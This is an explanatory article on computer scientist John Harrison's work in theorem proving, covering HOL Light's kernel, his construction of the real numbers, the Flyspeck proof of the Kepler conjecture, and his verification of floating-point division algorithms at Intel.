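# John Harrison: theorem proving at Cambridge, Intel and Amazon Web Services

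## Cambridge and Turku, 1990–1998: real numbers in a theorem prover

John Harrison is a computer scientist, trained at Cambridge, who proves with machine help that arithmetic hardware and software compute what they should. He wrote HOL Light, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs, and applied it to floating-point algorithms at Intel and later to cryptographic code at Amazon Web Services. Mathematicians know HOL Light for a different reason: Thomas Hales's team, with Harrison playing a large part, used it to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Harrison gives the sequence of his posts on his home page:

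- 1990–1995: research in Mike Gordon's group at the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory
- 1995–1996: Åbo Akademi University and the Turku Centre for Computer Science, Finland
- 1996–1998: research associate at Cambridge, working on floating-point verification
- 1998 to about 2017: Intel
- since about 2018: the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services

### Proofs, kernels and rounding

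Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a precise specification, instead of only testing it. Testing can be enough for a function of one single-precision number, which occupies 32 bits, because an engineer can run the function on all of its roughly four billion inputs. Harrison (1999) points out in *Floating point verification in HOL Light* that testing every input is infeasible with two inputs or with 64-bit numbers, and even a large test suite then guarantees nothing about the cases it leaves out.

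A proof about a realistic algorithm contains far more small steps than anyone can reliably check by eye, so people use a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover. A person builds the proof with the machine's help, and the machine checks every step. In *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk describe a wide range of these systems, from programs that only check detailed human proofs to powerful provers that need occasional guidance. For example, to show that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers, the user chooses induction on m. The machine splits the goal into the case m = 0 and the step from m to m + 1, then proves both by rewriting with facts it already has.

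Proof assistants are large programs and have bugs. The LCF approach, named after a prover that Robin Milner, Gordon and others built at Edinburgh in the 1970s, limits the harm those bugs can do. Theorems are a special type of data that only a small kernel can create, by applying basic rules of logic. One such rule takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns s = u. Anyone can write elaborate procedures that use the kernel. Harrison wrote one that proves, with a single command, that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Its code is several dozen pages long. A mistake in that code could make the procedure fail or return a different true theorem, but it could not produce a false one, because the procedure must still obtain its result through the kernel.

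Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits and a variable exponent. A decimal machine with four digits can store 5.083 and 5.084 but nothing in between, so it rounds 5.0837 to 5.084. The gap between neighbouring numbers is called a unit in the last place, or ulp. It is 0.001 here and 0.1 for numbers near 508.3. Rounding to the nearest available number keeps the error within half an ulp. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires this rounding by default for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, with ties going to the neighbour whose last bit is zero. The standard describes each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding. The exact results are real numbers, so formalizing these definitions in a proof assistant requires a theory of real numbers.

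### Gordon's group

When Harrison joined the Hardware Verification Group in 1990, it had no such theory. Gordon had come to Cambridge from Edinburgh early in the 1980s, aiming to verify computer hardware. Paulson (2018), a Cambridge colleague who had rebuilt LCF, recounts in the memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* that Gordon tried several special-purpose formalisms before settling on higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Few people favoured the choice, and Paulson admits that he did not. But higher-order logic suited circuits, because the signal on a wire is a function of time and a device is a relation between the signals on its wires. To verify an inverter, the user writes one formula stating that the output is the opposite of the input and another describing two transistors and their connections, then proves that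 the second implies the first.

This work produced the HOL proof assistant. Its first user, Avra Cohn, verified a major part of the design of VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor for military use. She then wrote a paper on the limits of her result because the marketing material had exaggerated it. By 1991 a survey listed over eighty HOL projects around the world.

These projects mostly needed whole numbers and bits. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, is unsure whether the provers of the early 1990s even had negative numbers. Real numbers were possible in principle, since L. S. Jutting had translated Edmund Landau's textbook construction of them into Automath, a Dutch proof checker, in the 1970s. Paulson recalls that his own community "didn't seem to want" real numbers.

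### The thesis

Harrison's dissertation, *Theorem proving with the real numbers* (1996), which he submitted that June under Gordon's supervision, describes how he constructed the reals in a theorem prover, developed analysis from them, and applied both.

Gordon's group extended HOL only by definitions, which introduce names for things the logic can already express and so cannot add a contradiction. Real numbers could be added quickly by declaring a new type and asserting their properties as axioms. These would be the usual laws of arithmetic and order, plus completeness, which says that every nonempty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound. (The rationals are not complete, because the fractions whose square is below 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions.) But one mistake in an axiom can make the whole system inconsistent, and then every statement becomes provable.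 Paulson connects the policy of using only definitions with Bertrand Russell's joke that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

*Constructing the Real Numbers in HOL* (Harrison, 1994) shows the work involved. Harrison followed Richard Dedekind, who identified a real number with the set of all rationals below it. Such a set, called a cut, is not empty, does not contain every rational, contains everything smaller than any of its members, and has no greatest member. Two cuts are easy to add, by adding each member of one to each member of the other. Multiplying them that way fails, because both sets extend to minus infinity and two large negative numbers have a large positive product. Textbooks mention the resulting split into cases without working through it, but someone using a proof assistant has to prove each case.

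Harrison avoided most of it by following a route John Conway had recommended. He went from the natural numbers to the positive rationals, then used cuts to construct the positive reals, and added zero and the negative numbers only at the end, as pairs (x, y) standing for x − y. To keep zero out of the fractions, he let a pair of natural numbers (x, y) stand for (x + 1)/(y + 1). He defined the reciprocal of a cut as the set of all w whose products with the members of the cut stay below some fixed d less than 1. The more obvious bound, 1 itself, fails for a cut at a rational number, because the resulting set has a greatest member and so is not a cut.

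The construction took him about two weeks. It came to 2,098 lines of code, which the machine expanded into 49,017 basic inferences in 14 minutes.

For the thesis he changed the method to a version of Georg Cantor's, which builds reals from converging sequences. Wiedijk, in *The µ-inverse for the HOL Light reals*, explains it compactly. A real number a ≥ 0 is represented by a sequence of natural numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which aₙ stays within a fixed distance of n times a. For √2 one can take 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, …, the multiples of √2 rounded down. The definition cannot mention a, which does not exist yet, so it demands instead that for some bound B and all m and n

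|n·aₘ − m·aₙ| ≤ B(m + n).

Dividing this by mn shows that aₘ/m and aₙ/n differ by at most B(1/m + 1/n), so the ratios converge. Two sequences represent the same real if their difference stays bounded. One adds reals by adding their sequences term by term, and can multiply them by composing the sequences. The construction does not use the rationals. As Wiedijk remarks of the reciprocal, the choice of definition does not matter once the key properties are proved, because later work uses only those properties.

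On top of the reals Harrison proved the standard theorems about limits, continuity, derivatives and power series. He defined the exponential, sine and cosine by their series, and π as twice the smallest positive zero of the cosine. For example, his proof that exp(x + y) = exp(x)·exp(y) treats exp(x + y)/exp(x) as a function of x, with y fixed. A procedure he had written for differentiating expressions shows, with a little manual simplification, that the derivative is zero everywhere. The function is therefore constant, and at x = 0 it equals exp(y). With this material the 1994 development grew to 10,080 lines and took several months, on and off. Much of that time went on tedious arithmetic that a human reader would skip. Users had to keep in mind that functions in HOL always return a value, even for 0/0, which is provably 0. The thesis added a theory of integration, using the Kurzweil–Henstock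 gauge integral, a generalisation of Riemann's.

Some of this tedious work can be automated. Alfred Tarski had shown that an algorithm can settle any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, rational constants, and logical connectives and quantifiers. In *A HOL decision procedure for elementary real algebra*, Harrison (1993) implemented such an algorithm inside HOL. It works by removing quantifiers, for instance by replacing "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. When no variables remain, the procedure only has to do a calculation. Its answers are theorems because it goes through HOL's kernel.

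For harder calculations, Harrison and Laurent Théry used Maple, a commercial computer algebra system, without trusting its answers. *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* describes their method, in which Maple finds an answer and HOL checks it. Factoring a polynomial is hard, for example, but multiplying the factors to check them is easy. Finding an integral may take ingenuity, but checking it takes only routine differentiation. A bug in Maple can therefore waste the user's time but cannot lead to a false theorem. The method is limited to problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

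The floating-point chapter, near the end, discusses what "correct" should mean for a floating-point operation and then verifies two algorithms, one for square roots and one for natural logarithms. The logarithm uses CORDIC, a family of methods that need little beyond shifts, additions and a small table. In *Floating Point Verification*, Harrison later called these algorithms rather simple and noted that he had used an ad hoc number format instead of IEEE 754. The proofs showed that the mathematics was feasible, but they did not yet cover anything a chip maker would ship.

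The thesis won a UK Distinguished Dissertation award, and Springer published it as a book in 1998. Paulson, who examined the thesis, calls it "extraordinary". He credits it with taking the field from almost no arithmetic to enough real analysis to verify actual floating-point algorithms.

### The Pentium bug

Paulson also says that Harrison decided to devote his doctoral research to floating-point arithmetic after the Pentium division bug.

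The bug, usually called FDIV after the processor's division instruction, made Intel's Pentium return slightly wrong quotients for certain pairs of numbers. The chip's division algorithm used a lookup table with missing entries. Intel said a faulty script had dropped five of them. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuitry and found sixteen missing, only five of which can cause a wrong answer. He traced all sixteen to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. If he is right, checking that the chip contained the intended table would not have caught the bug, because the intended table was wrong. Intel at first treated the bug as a minor technical problem and made customers show that it affected them. According to Tom's Hardware's *It's been 30 years since Intel's infamous Pentium FDIV bug*, Intel gave in and announced a recall on 20 December 1994, and reported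 the cost as $475 million in its annual report.

The dates do not fit Paulson's order of events. The trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* reported the flaw on 7 November 1994, according to *Intel*, a company history on the website Abort Retry Fail. By then Harrison had been in Gordon's group for four years. He had presented a first construction of the reals, *Constructing the real numbers in HOL* (Harrison 1992), at a workshop in Leuven on 21–24 September 1992. The decision procedure and the first work with Maple followed in 1993. He also planned to work on floating point. The 1994 paper reports that he had already verified a "toy" square-root circuit and hoped to go on to realistic ones. That paper cites as forthcoming an article that came out in 1993, so he probably wrote it well before anyone outside Intel had heard of the flaw.

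The bug more plausibly influenced the work that followed. Harrison wrote his proposal for a project on industrial floating-point algorithms on 9 February 1995, seven weeks after the recall, and later papers and talks cite the Pentium as a reason for the work. This is closer to Paulson's account in his 2018 memoir, where he writes only that floating-point arithmetic had suddenly become urgent and that Harrison tackled it.

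### Turku and readable proofs

Before that project began, Harrison spent a year in Finland with Ralph Back's Programming Methods Research Group, where he worked on the complaint that nobody could read HOL proofs. The HOL proof that addition is commutative, for example, consists of an instruction to use induction and an instruction to rewrite. It is procedural, meaning that it lists commands, and a reader has to replay them on a machine to know what is true at each point. Harrison conceded in *A Mizar Mode for HOL* that even experts had to do this.

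Mizar, a system that Andrzej Trybulec's team developed in Białystok, Poland, uses a declarative style. The author writes down the successive statements, as in a textbook, and the machine works out why each follows from the ones before. In outline, a proof that the square of an even number is even might read:

```
let n be num;
assume n is even;
then consider k such that n = 2 * k;
then n * n = 2 * (k * n);
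hence thesis;
```

Harrison saw that most of these keywords correspond to existing HOL commands, called tactics, that transform the current goal. "Assume" matches the tactic that moves the hypothesis of an implication into the list of available facts, and "let" matches the one that removes a "for all". HOL mainly lacked a way to label assumptions so that later lines could cite them, which he added in half an hour. He also needed stronger automation for the small steps between lines, which a Mizar author justifies with "by" and a list of earlier facts. HOL still reduced every line to kernel inferences, and a user could mix the two styles in one proof or attach a custom HOL procedure to a "by", which Mizar did not allow.

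Harrison thought the usual HOL commands might work better than this style for many verification tasks and for proofs that rely on heavy decision procedures. The idea spread to Don Syme's DECLARE and to Isar, the structured proof language of the prover Isabelle, and later to miz3, a second Mizar-like interface for HOL Light.

### The exponential function

Harrison returned to Cambridge in September 1996 to start the floating-point project, with funding from a British research council, the EPSRC. He asked industrial sites for a realistic target, and on their advice chose a published, table-driven algorithm for the exponential function. Algorithms of this kind typically split the input so that

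eˣ = 2ᵐ · 2^(j/32) · eʳ

with whole numbers m and j and a very small remainder r. Multiplying by 2ᵐ only changes the exponent, the middle factor comes from a stored table, and a short polynomial approximates the last. Each stage brings its own error, and the question is how large the total can get.

Requiring perfect rounding for functions such as e^x would be too demanding. The value of e^1.626 is 5.083499996…, which a machine with four decimal digits must round to either 5.083 or 5.084. The halfway point, 5.0835, is less than four billionths away, so rounding correctly takes far more accuracy than four digits. Harrison calls this problem by its traditional name, the table maker's dilemma. It is probably why IEEE 754 sets no requirement for such functions. The usual substitute, and the one relevant here, is a proven limit on the error in ulps.

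The basic operations inside the algorithm do have to obey the standard, so he first translated the central parts of the 1985 version of IEEE 754 into HOL, guided by Paul Miner's earlier formalization of a related standard in another prover, PVS. He represented each number as a triple of natural numbers for sign, exponent and fraction, and defined a function that gives each finite triple its real value. Addition takes the two values, adds them exactly and rounds, with separate clauses for infinities, signed zeros and invalid operands. For simplicity, he used a single "not a number" value where the standard allows many, and left out the raising of exceptions. He then wrote the algorithm in a small programming language whose meaning he had defined in HOL. A procedure reduced the program's correctness to a series of purely mathematical statements, which he proved. Bounding the polynomial's error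 required adding mathematics to HOL, including Sturm's theorem, which counts the real roots of a polynomial in an interval.

The 112-page *Floating point verification in HOL Light* (Harrison 1997) presents the first machine-checked proof of an algorithm for a transcendental function against a formal definition of IEEE 754. The algorithm already had a published error analysis, done by hand. Harrison found one minor error and a few missing details in that analysis, but confirmed its main conclusion and slightly strengthened it. He noted that he had verified an algorithm written in a precise notation, not an actual chip or library.

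Intel noticed the work. It probably appealed to the company because Harrison had checked the kind of algorithm that industry uses against the standard that manufacturers were trying to meet, and had found a mistake that the published proof had missed. In 1998 he joined Intel as a senior software engineer to design and verify mathematical algorithms.

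## HOL Light and the mathematics proved in it

Harrison carried out the exponential proof in HOL Light, his reconstruction of Gordon's HOL, and kept using the system at Intel. He began HOL Light with Konrad Slind, who had written a version of HOL called hol90. Together they extracted hol90's simple core. Harrison wrote the rest over several years and, according to the early HOL Light manual, eventually rewrote almost all of the hol90 code.

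Harrison wanted a smaller and cleaner system. Any rule he could derive from others could stay out of the kernel, which left fewer places where a mistake could let the system prove something false. HOL Light also has little old code, which helps users extend it because the whole system is an OCaml program and they add to it by writing more OCaml.

### What the kernel contains

In *HOL Light from the foundations*, Harrison (2023) says the entire kernel is 430 lines long. It has ten rules of inference, two mechanisms for making definitions, and three axioms. He says HOL Light is arguably the computer-age descendant of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

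Every expression in HOL Light has a type. There are two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. The notation λx. t means the function that takes x to t. A statement is an expression whose value is true or false. Equality is also a function, so s = t is shorthand for (=) s t. The function (=) s tests whether its argument, here t, equals s.

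Harrison, in *HOL Light*, an overview from 2009, lists the ten rules. The table leaves out most of the bookkeeping about assumptions.

| Rule | Starting from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REFL | nothing | t = t |
| TRANS | s = t and t = u | s = u |
| MK_COMB | s = t and u = v | s(u) = t(v) |
| ABS | s = t | (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | nothing | (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | nothing | p, on the assumption that p |
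| EQ_MP | p = q and p | q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | a proof of p from q, and of q from p | p = q |
| INST | a theorem with variables | the theorem with other terms in their place |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem with type variables | the theorem with other types in their place |

Harrison defines "and", "not" and "for all" using equality, so they do not appear in HOL Light's primitive rules. "True" abbreviates (λp. p) = (λp. p), which follows immediately from REFL, the rule that anything equals itself. "P holds for all x" means that P equals the function that returns "true" for every x. "False" is the statement that every proposition p holds, and "not p" means that p implies "false".

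One definition mechanism introduces a new constant as a name for an existing expression, and the other introduces a new type modelled on a nonempty part of an existing type. The axiom of extensionality makes two functions equal if they agree on every input. The axiom of infinity provides infinitely many individuals, from which Harrison constructs the natural numbers. The axiom of choice supplies an operator that picks an object with a given property, if one exists. Without this axiom, HOL Light could not prove that every statement is either true or false.

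### From s = t to t = s

None of the ten rules turns an equation round. To get t = s from s = t, one has to go through the following steps:

1. s = t, which is given.
2. (=) = (=), by REFL.
3. (=) s = (=) t, by MK_COMB from lines 2 and 1.
4. s = s, by REFL.
5. (s = s) = (t = s), by MK_COMB from lines 3 and 4.
6. t = s, by EQ_MP from lines 5 and 4.

Line 3 means that testing for equality with s is the same as testing for equality with t. Line 5 applies both tests to s. The first test succeeds, by line 4, so the second does too.

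An inference rule in HOL Light is an OCaml function that returns a theorem, so a programmer can write the six steps once as a new function and call it like a built-in rule. Other functions can call that one, and after enough layers a single command can carry out thousands of kernel steps.

One of HOL Light's larger tools is MESON, Harrison's prover for first-order logic, which quantifies only over individual objects. Harrison's example is the theorem that there is exactly one x with x = f(g(x)) if and only if there is exactly one y with y = g(f(y)). MESON can prove this when given only the statement. A person might prove it by taking y = g(x), checking that it works, and then showing that a second such y would produce a second x.

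MESON uses model elimination, a method that Donald Loveland published in 1968. It starts from the assumption that the goal is false and works backwards to find a contradiction. Each fact it uses may require others, and most attempts fail. The search works on ordinary data instead of creating theorems, so it can try steps and backtrack quickly. Once MESON has a complete proof, it replays the steps through the kernel, much as Harrison and Théry had used HOL to check Maple's answers.

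### Checking the checker

Proofs in HOL Light depend on its kernel being correct. In his 2005 talk *Verifying the Verifier*, Harrison described two main ways to get a correct prover: prove its code correct, or base it on a small kernel. HOL Light already had a small kernel, and he tried to verify that kernel as well.

Some people thought it unnecessary to verify a prover. In his 2006 talk *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison summarized their position, which he called the robust view. It holds that provers have bugs, but that these are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, and that mistakes in the specification are more likely. On this view, even the flakiest prover is far more reliable than most proofs done by hand.

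In a paper, Harrison describes how he built a detailed but imperfect model of HOL Light's kernel inside HOL Light itself. He then interpreted its logic in terms of sets, with each type standing for a set and each function for a function between sets. He proved that the logic's rules lead only from true statements to true statements, so they can never prove "false" and the logic is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stands in the way of the full result. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison therefore proved two versions that come close:

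- He removed the axiom of infinity from the logic he was studying, but kept it in the HOL Light in which he did the proof. Every type in the weaker logic can then stand for a finite set, and ordinary HOL Light can construct a collection large enough to hold them all.
- He studied the full logic, but added an axiom to the HOL Light in which he did the proof. This axiom asserts that there is an infinite set larger than any that HOL can otherwise construct.

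A practical objection is that a faulty prover might wrongly prove itself correct, so self-verification does not replace a check by a different system. It is still useful because it makes the author state every condition on every rule, and if one is forgotten, a proof step will probably fail.

Harrison's model left out definitions, though he wrote that adding them "seems straightforward enough". Myreen, Owens and Kumar built on his formalization in a plan for verified versions of HOL Light. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues then extended the proof to definitions and linked it to an actual kernel, which they wrote in CakeML, a relative of OCaml with a verified compiler.

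The work led to Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light presented in 2022. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes its main theorem, that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the machine code that runs, whereas Harrison had verified only a model. Candle also accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax as HOL Light.

Users must still trust some things. The Candle team did its proof in HOL4, another descendant of Gordon's system with its own kernel. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so by Gödel's theorem the proof must assume something beyond that logic. The processor must behave as the formal model describes, and a small piece of C code must pass the output to the screen correctly. People who use HOL Light itself also rely on OCaml, whose type checker prevents other code from forging theorems. No verified prover can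 check whether a user's definitions match what the user intended.

Harrison's robust view is more convincing for honest mistakes than for a person or program looking for a loophole. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a bug in Lean, a newer prover popular with mathematicians. The company deliberately constructed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough for a screenshot, and Lean accepted it. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

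### Prime numbers and Euclidean space

Harrison's best-known solo proof in pure mathematics is of the prime number theorem. He dedicated the proof to Gordon for Gordon's sixtieth birthday. The theorem describes how the primes thin out. It states that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, tends to 1 as x grows. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and x/ln x is about 72,382, so the ratio is about 1.08.

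Jeremy Avigad's team had already proved the prime number theorem in Isabelle. They followed an argument by Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős that avoids complex numbers but is long and intricate. Harrison instead formalized a short analytic proof by Donald Newman. The proof uses the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, for complex values of s. The first main step shows that the function, suitably extended, is never zero where the real part of s is 1. The second uses an integral around a closed curve to derive a statement about primes from this fact.

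Newman's proof is short on paper because its readers already know complex analysis. HOL Light did not have enough of it, so Harrison first had to formalize the subject up to Cauchy's integral formula, which gives the value of a well-behaved function inside a curve from its values on the curve. His work therefore contributed more to the results that later HOL Light users could build on than to mathematicians' knowledge of primes.

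Harrison's theory of Euclidean space in HOL Light covers geometry and analysis in any number of dimensions. HOL's types cannot depend on numbers, so he represented the dimension by a type. He defined the vector type real^N as the functions from a finite type N to the real numbers, and for real^3 the finite type has three elements. A theorem about real^N holds in every dimension, and the kernel rule INST_TYPE specializes it to three dimensions.

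The library includes topology, convexity, measure and integration. Among its theorems is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves some point where it was. Geometers often begin a proof by assuming, "without loss of generality", that a point is at the origin, and Harrison automated this step. His tool justifies the choice of axes using a database of theorems about which properties shifting, scaling and rotating preserve. The algebra that follows is often much simpler.

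### Flyspeck

Much of that library grew to meet the needs of Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture states that no packing of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the cannonball stack, which fills about 74% (π/√18). Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, with 300 pages of mathematics and 40,000 lines of computer code. After four years the referees reported that they could not certify the proof because they had "run out of energy". In January 2003 Hales announced that he would have it checked by machine.

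Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explain what the machine checked. They take balls of radius 1 and describe a packing by the set V of their centres. The formal theorem states that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. Dividing by r³ gives the density, apart from effects at the boundary. The second term then becomes c/r, which vanishes as the sphere grows.

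The proof supposes that some packing is denser and reduces the problem to a small cluster of balls around a central one. A graph describes how the balls in the cluster are arranged. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to prove that a list of possible graphs is complete, and the final version of the list contains 18,762 graphs. For each graph, the distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy a system of inequalities. The last step is to show that none of these systems has a solution.

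Hales and colleagues give a small example of such a system:

x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 6, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15

The first and third inequalities force y to be at most 1. Then x − 1.42y is at least 3.58, which contradicts the fourth. For larger systems, an outside program finds how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction, and HOL Light only has to add them up. Alexey Solovyev, building on earlier work by Steven Obua, used this method on 43,078 systems, which take about 15 hours to check.

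Hundreds of inequalities involving square roots and trigonometric functions were harder. Solovyev's program split their domains into pieces and computed guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each. It could not use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, because every calculation had to produce a theorem. The computation took about 5,000 processor-hours.

The team announced completion on 10 August 2014. Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, put its size at hundreds of thousands of lines of proof script and billions of primitive inferences. In the announcement, Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) credited Harrison with "HOL Light libraries and support" and listed Solovyev as chief programmer. Many other people formalized the ordinary mathematics. Harrison also co-wrote, with five others, a 2010 paper that corrected the most significant error found in the original proof. His main contribution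 was thus HOL Light and the general theory on which most of the project relied. Hales devised the plan, and other members of the team produced most of the proof specific to Kepler's problem.

The finished proof also requires more trust than a single run of HOL Light would, because the team never assembled the whole proof in one session. In one session, HOL Light proved that the Kepler conjecture follows from the nonlinear inequalities and the classification of graphs. Someone had to translate the statement of the classification from Isabelle by hand, and Hales and colleagues call this their "single greatest vulnerability to error". They also used a modified HOL Light to combine inequalities proved in parallel sessions. As a further check, they replayed the main argument in HOL Zero, another prover in the family. They corrected hundreds of small errors, but the conjecture and the general outline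 of its proof remained intact.

### One hundred theorems

In 1999 Paul and Jack Abad compiled a list of the hundred greatest theorems. Freek Wiedijk has long tracked which of them people have formalized, and in which systems. In *Formalizing 100 Theorems* (2026) he calls the selection "rather arbitrary" and notes that most of the theorems seem elementary. Wheeler, who writes about the prover Metamath, observes that people use the list to judge proof systems, "rightly or wrongly".

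*A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (Nawaz, Malik and colleagues, 2019) credits Harrison with 84 of the 100 theorems. Wiedijk's page cites "John", presumably Harrison, for the view that all but the hardest are no serious challenge "given a week or two". The total reflects the breadth of his library more than the difficulty of his proofs, since Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes counts as much as the prime number theorem.

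HOL Light and Mizar led the ranking in 2008. Lean had only 29 of the theorems in April 2020 and, according to Commelin's *Remaining 100 theorems* (2024), still lacked 20 in November 2024, including the prime number theorem. As of 1 November 2026, all 100 have been formalized in at least one system, and Lean has the most, followed by HOL Light and then Isabelle.

The last of these theorems to be formalized was Fermat's Last Theorem, which an internal Anthropic model formalized in Lean in September 2026. Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof of it, congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. HOL Light's newer entries also include work by an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, in one case together with Harrison.

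### Two books' worth of explanation

Harrison has also written about the field for people outside it. His *Handbook of Practical Logic and Automated Reasoning* (2009) explains the main methods and includes working OCaml programs for them that readers can run and change. It starts with propositional logic and truth tables, then covers first-order provers like MESON and procedures for arithmetic and algebra. Near the end he builds a small LCF-style prover, and the last chapter covers the limits that Gödel and others discovered.

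In a history written with Josef Urban and Freek Wiedijk, Harrison considers why researchers in the 1950s worked almost entirely on full automation, even though checking a proof with human help looks easier than finding one automatically. They suggest that checking seemed dull amid the excitement about artificial intelligence. It also required a good language for communicating proofs to a machine, which is hard to design. Using the computers of the time was also slow, since a user might submit a job overnight and learn the next day that it had failed because of a typing error. Interest in interactive proving grew as progress on fully automatic systems slowed. In 1966 a system called SAM V helped its users prove an open conjecture about lattices, now known as SAM's Lemma.

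That history, published in 2014, describes interactive proof as "likely to be the only way to formalize most non-trivial theorems", a judgement that language models have since made out of date.

Harrison still maintains HOL Light in 2026. The code is free to use and modify, and its official repository, under his GitHub account, lists 15 contributors.

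## Intel, 1998–2017: verifying floating-point arithmetic

When Harrison arrived at Intel, the company was preparing Itanium, the first processor to use IA-64, a 64-bit architecture developed with Hewlett-Packard. Because Itanium has no single instruction for division, a short program has to compute a/b, starting with an instruction that approximates 1/b to about nine bits and ending with a quotient that is correct to the last bit. Intel offered recommended programs for use in compilers and libraries. Much of Harrison's work was proving such programs correct in HOL Light, and he did the same for square roots and for functions such as sine and tangent.

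Harrison explains the advantages of leaving division to software in *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms*. Many divisions can overlap, because the processor can start a new multiplication while others are still in progress. A programmer who needs only moderate accuracy, for graphics, for example, can substitute a faster program. Division is also rare enough that the designers might do better to use the chip area for something else.

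Harrison (2025), in *Learning about Computer Arithmetic by Formally Verifying It*, recalls that he was largely ignorant of computer arithmetic when he started. Results were scattered across papers, and some tricks were hardly written down. He began by verifying existing code, and this eventually led to new implementations, which he found "much more satisfying".

### Why testing and bit-level tools fall short

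An adder for Intel's 80-bit floating-point format has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, as Harrison (2010) notes in *Formal Proofs of Floating-Point Algorithms*. Testing is especially slow before a chip exists, because engineers have to simulate it. In *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, Harrison (2006) estimated that designers introduced about 8,000 bugs while developing the Pentium 4. Intel caught nearly all of them before manufacturing the chip.

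The hardware industry already had automatic alternatives to testing, such as model checkers, which treat a circuit as a finite system of bits and check whether it can ever violate its specification. These tools suit an adder, since it is easy to specify which output bits should follow from which input bits. But the natural specification of a sine function is a statement about real numbers. In his 2007 survey, Harrison wrote that bit-level specifications become progressively harder for division and square root and seem "quite impractical" for functions like sine. The programs he verified were short, between 5 and 150 lines and often without loops, but the proofs drew on number theory and analysis.

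Harrison divided the problem into three levels. The lowest is the circuit, a network of logic gates. The middle level consists of basic operations such as adding and multiplying, which must round as the IEEE 754 standard requires. The highest consists of algorithms that use those operations to compute a quotient or a sine. Harrison worked at the highest level and assumed that the basic operations were correct. "Proving my assumptions is someone else's job", he told audiences. Other people at Intel proved the basic operations correct with a tool that combined theorem proving and model checking.

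Harrison's theorems assume that the processor does basic arithmetic correctly. If it multiplied wrongly, a verified program could still return a wrong quotient. Someone could also make a mistake while copying a verified program into a compiler, so Intel kept large test suites as well.

### Division

The Itanium programs improve the rough reciprocal with Newton's method. If y is an approximation to 1/a, the next approximation is

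y' = y(2 − ay).

For a = 3 and y = 0.3, this gives 0.3 × (2 − 0.9) = 0.33. The relative error (the error as a fraction of the true value, 1/3) falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Another step gives 0.3333, with a relative error of 0.0001. If y is (1 + ε)/a, then 2 − ay is 1 − ε and the product is (1 − ε²)/a, so each step squares the relative error and roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Itanium's starting value has a relative error of at most 2^−8.86. Without rounding along the way, two steps would reduce this to about 2^−35, far smaller than the 24 bits of a single-precision number require.

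Getting the last digit right is harder. Suppose a decimal machine with four digits has to divide 2 by 3. The best reciprocal of 3 it can store is 0.3333. Doubling that gives 0.6666, but the correctly rounded quotient is 0.6667. Peter Markstein had published a remedy in 1990, for IBM's RS/6000 computers. Given an approximate quotient q and an approximate reciprocal y of b, the program computes

r = a − bq
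q' = q + ry.

Here r is the remainder, and ry is roughly the difference between the exact quotient and q. In the example, r is 2 − 3 × 0.6666 = 0.0002. So q' is 0.6666 + 0.0002 × 0.3333 = 0.66666666, which rounds to 0.6667.

Both lines rely on fused multiply-add, which computes xy + z and rounds only once, at the end. A machine without it would round 3 × 0.6666 = 1.9998 to 2.000 before subtracting, get a remainder of 0, and leave the wrong answer unchanged. Markstein stated without proof that r never needs rounding. Harrison proved it in HOL Light and found the proof "surprisingly messy".

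Markstein's theorem guarantees that q' is correctly rounded if q is within one ulp of a/b and y is the correctly rounded value of 1/b. Computing such a y takes time because it requires a good approximation followed by two more operations, each of which must wait for the previous step to finish.

While formalizing the theorem, Harrison noticed that Markstein's proof used only part of that condition, namely that the relative error of y is below 1/2^p, where p is the precision in binary digits. A correctly rounded y always meets this limit, but other values of y can too.

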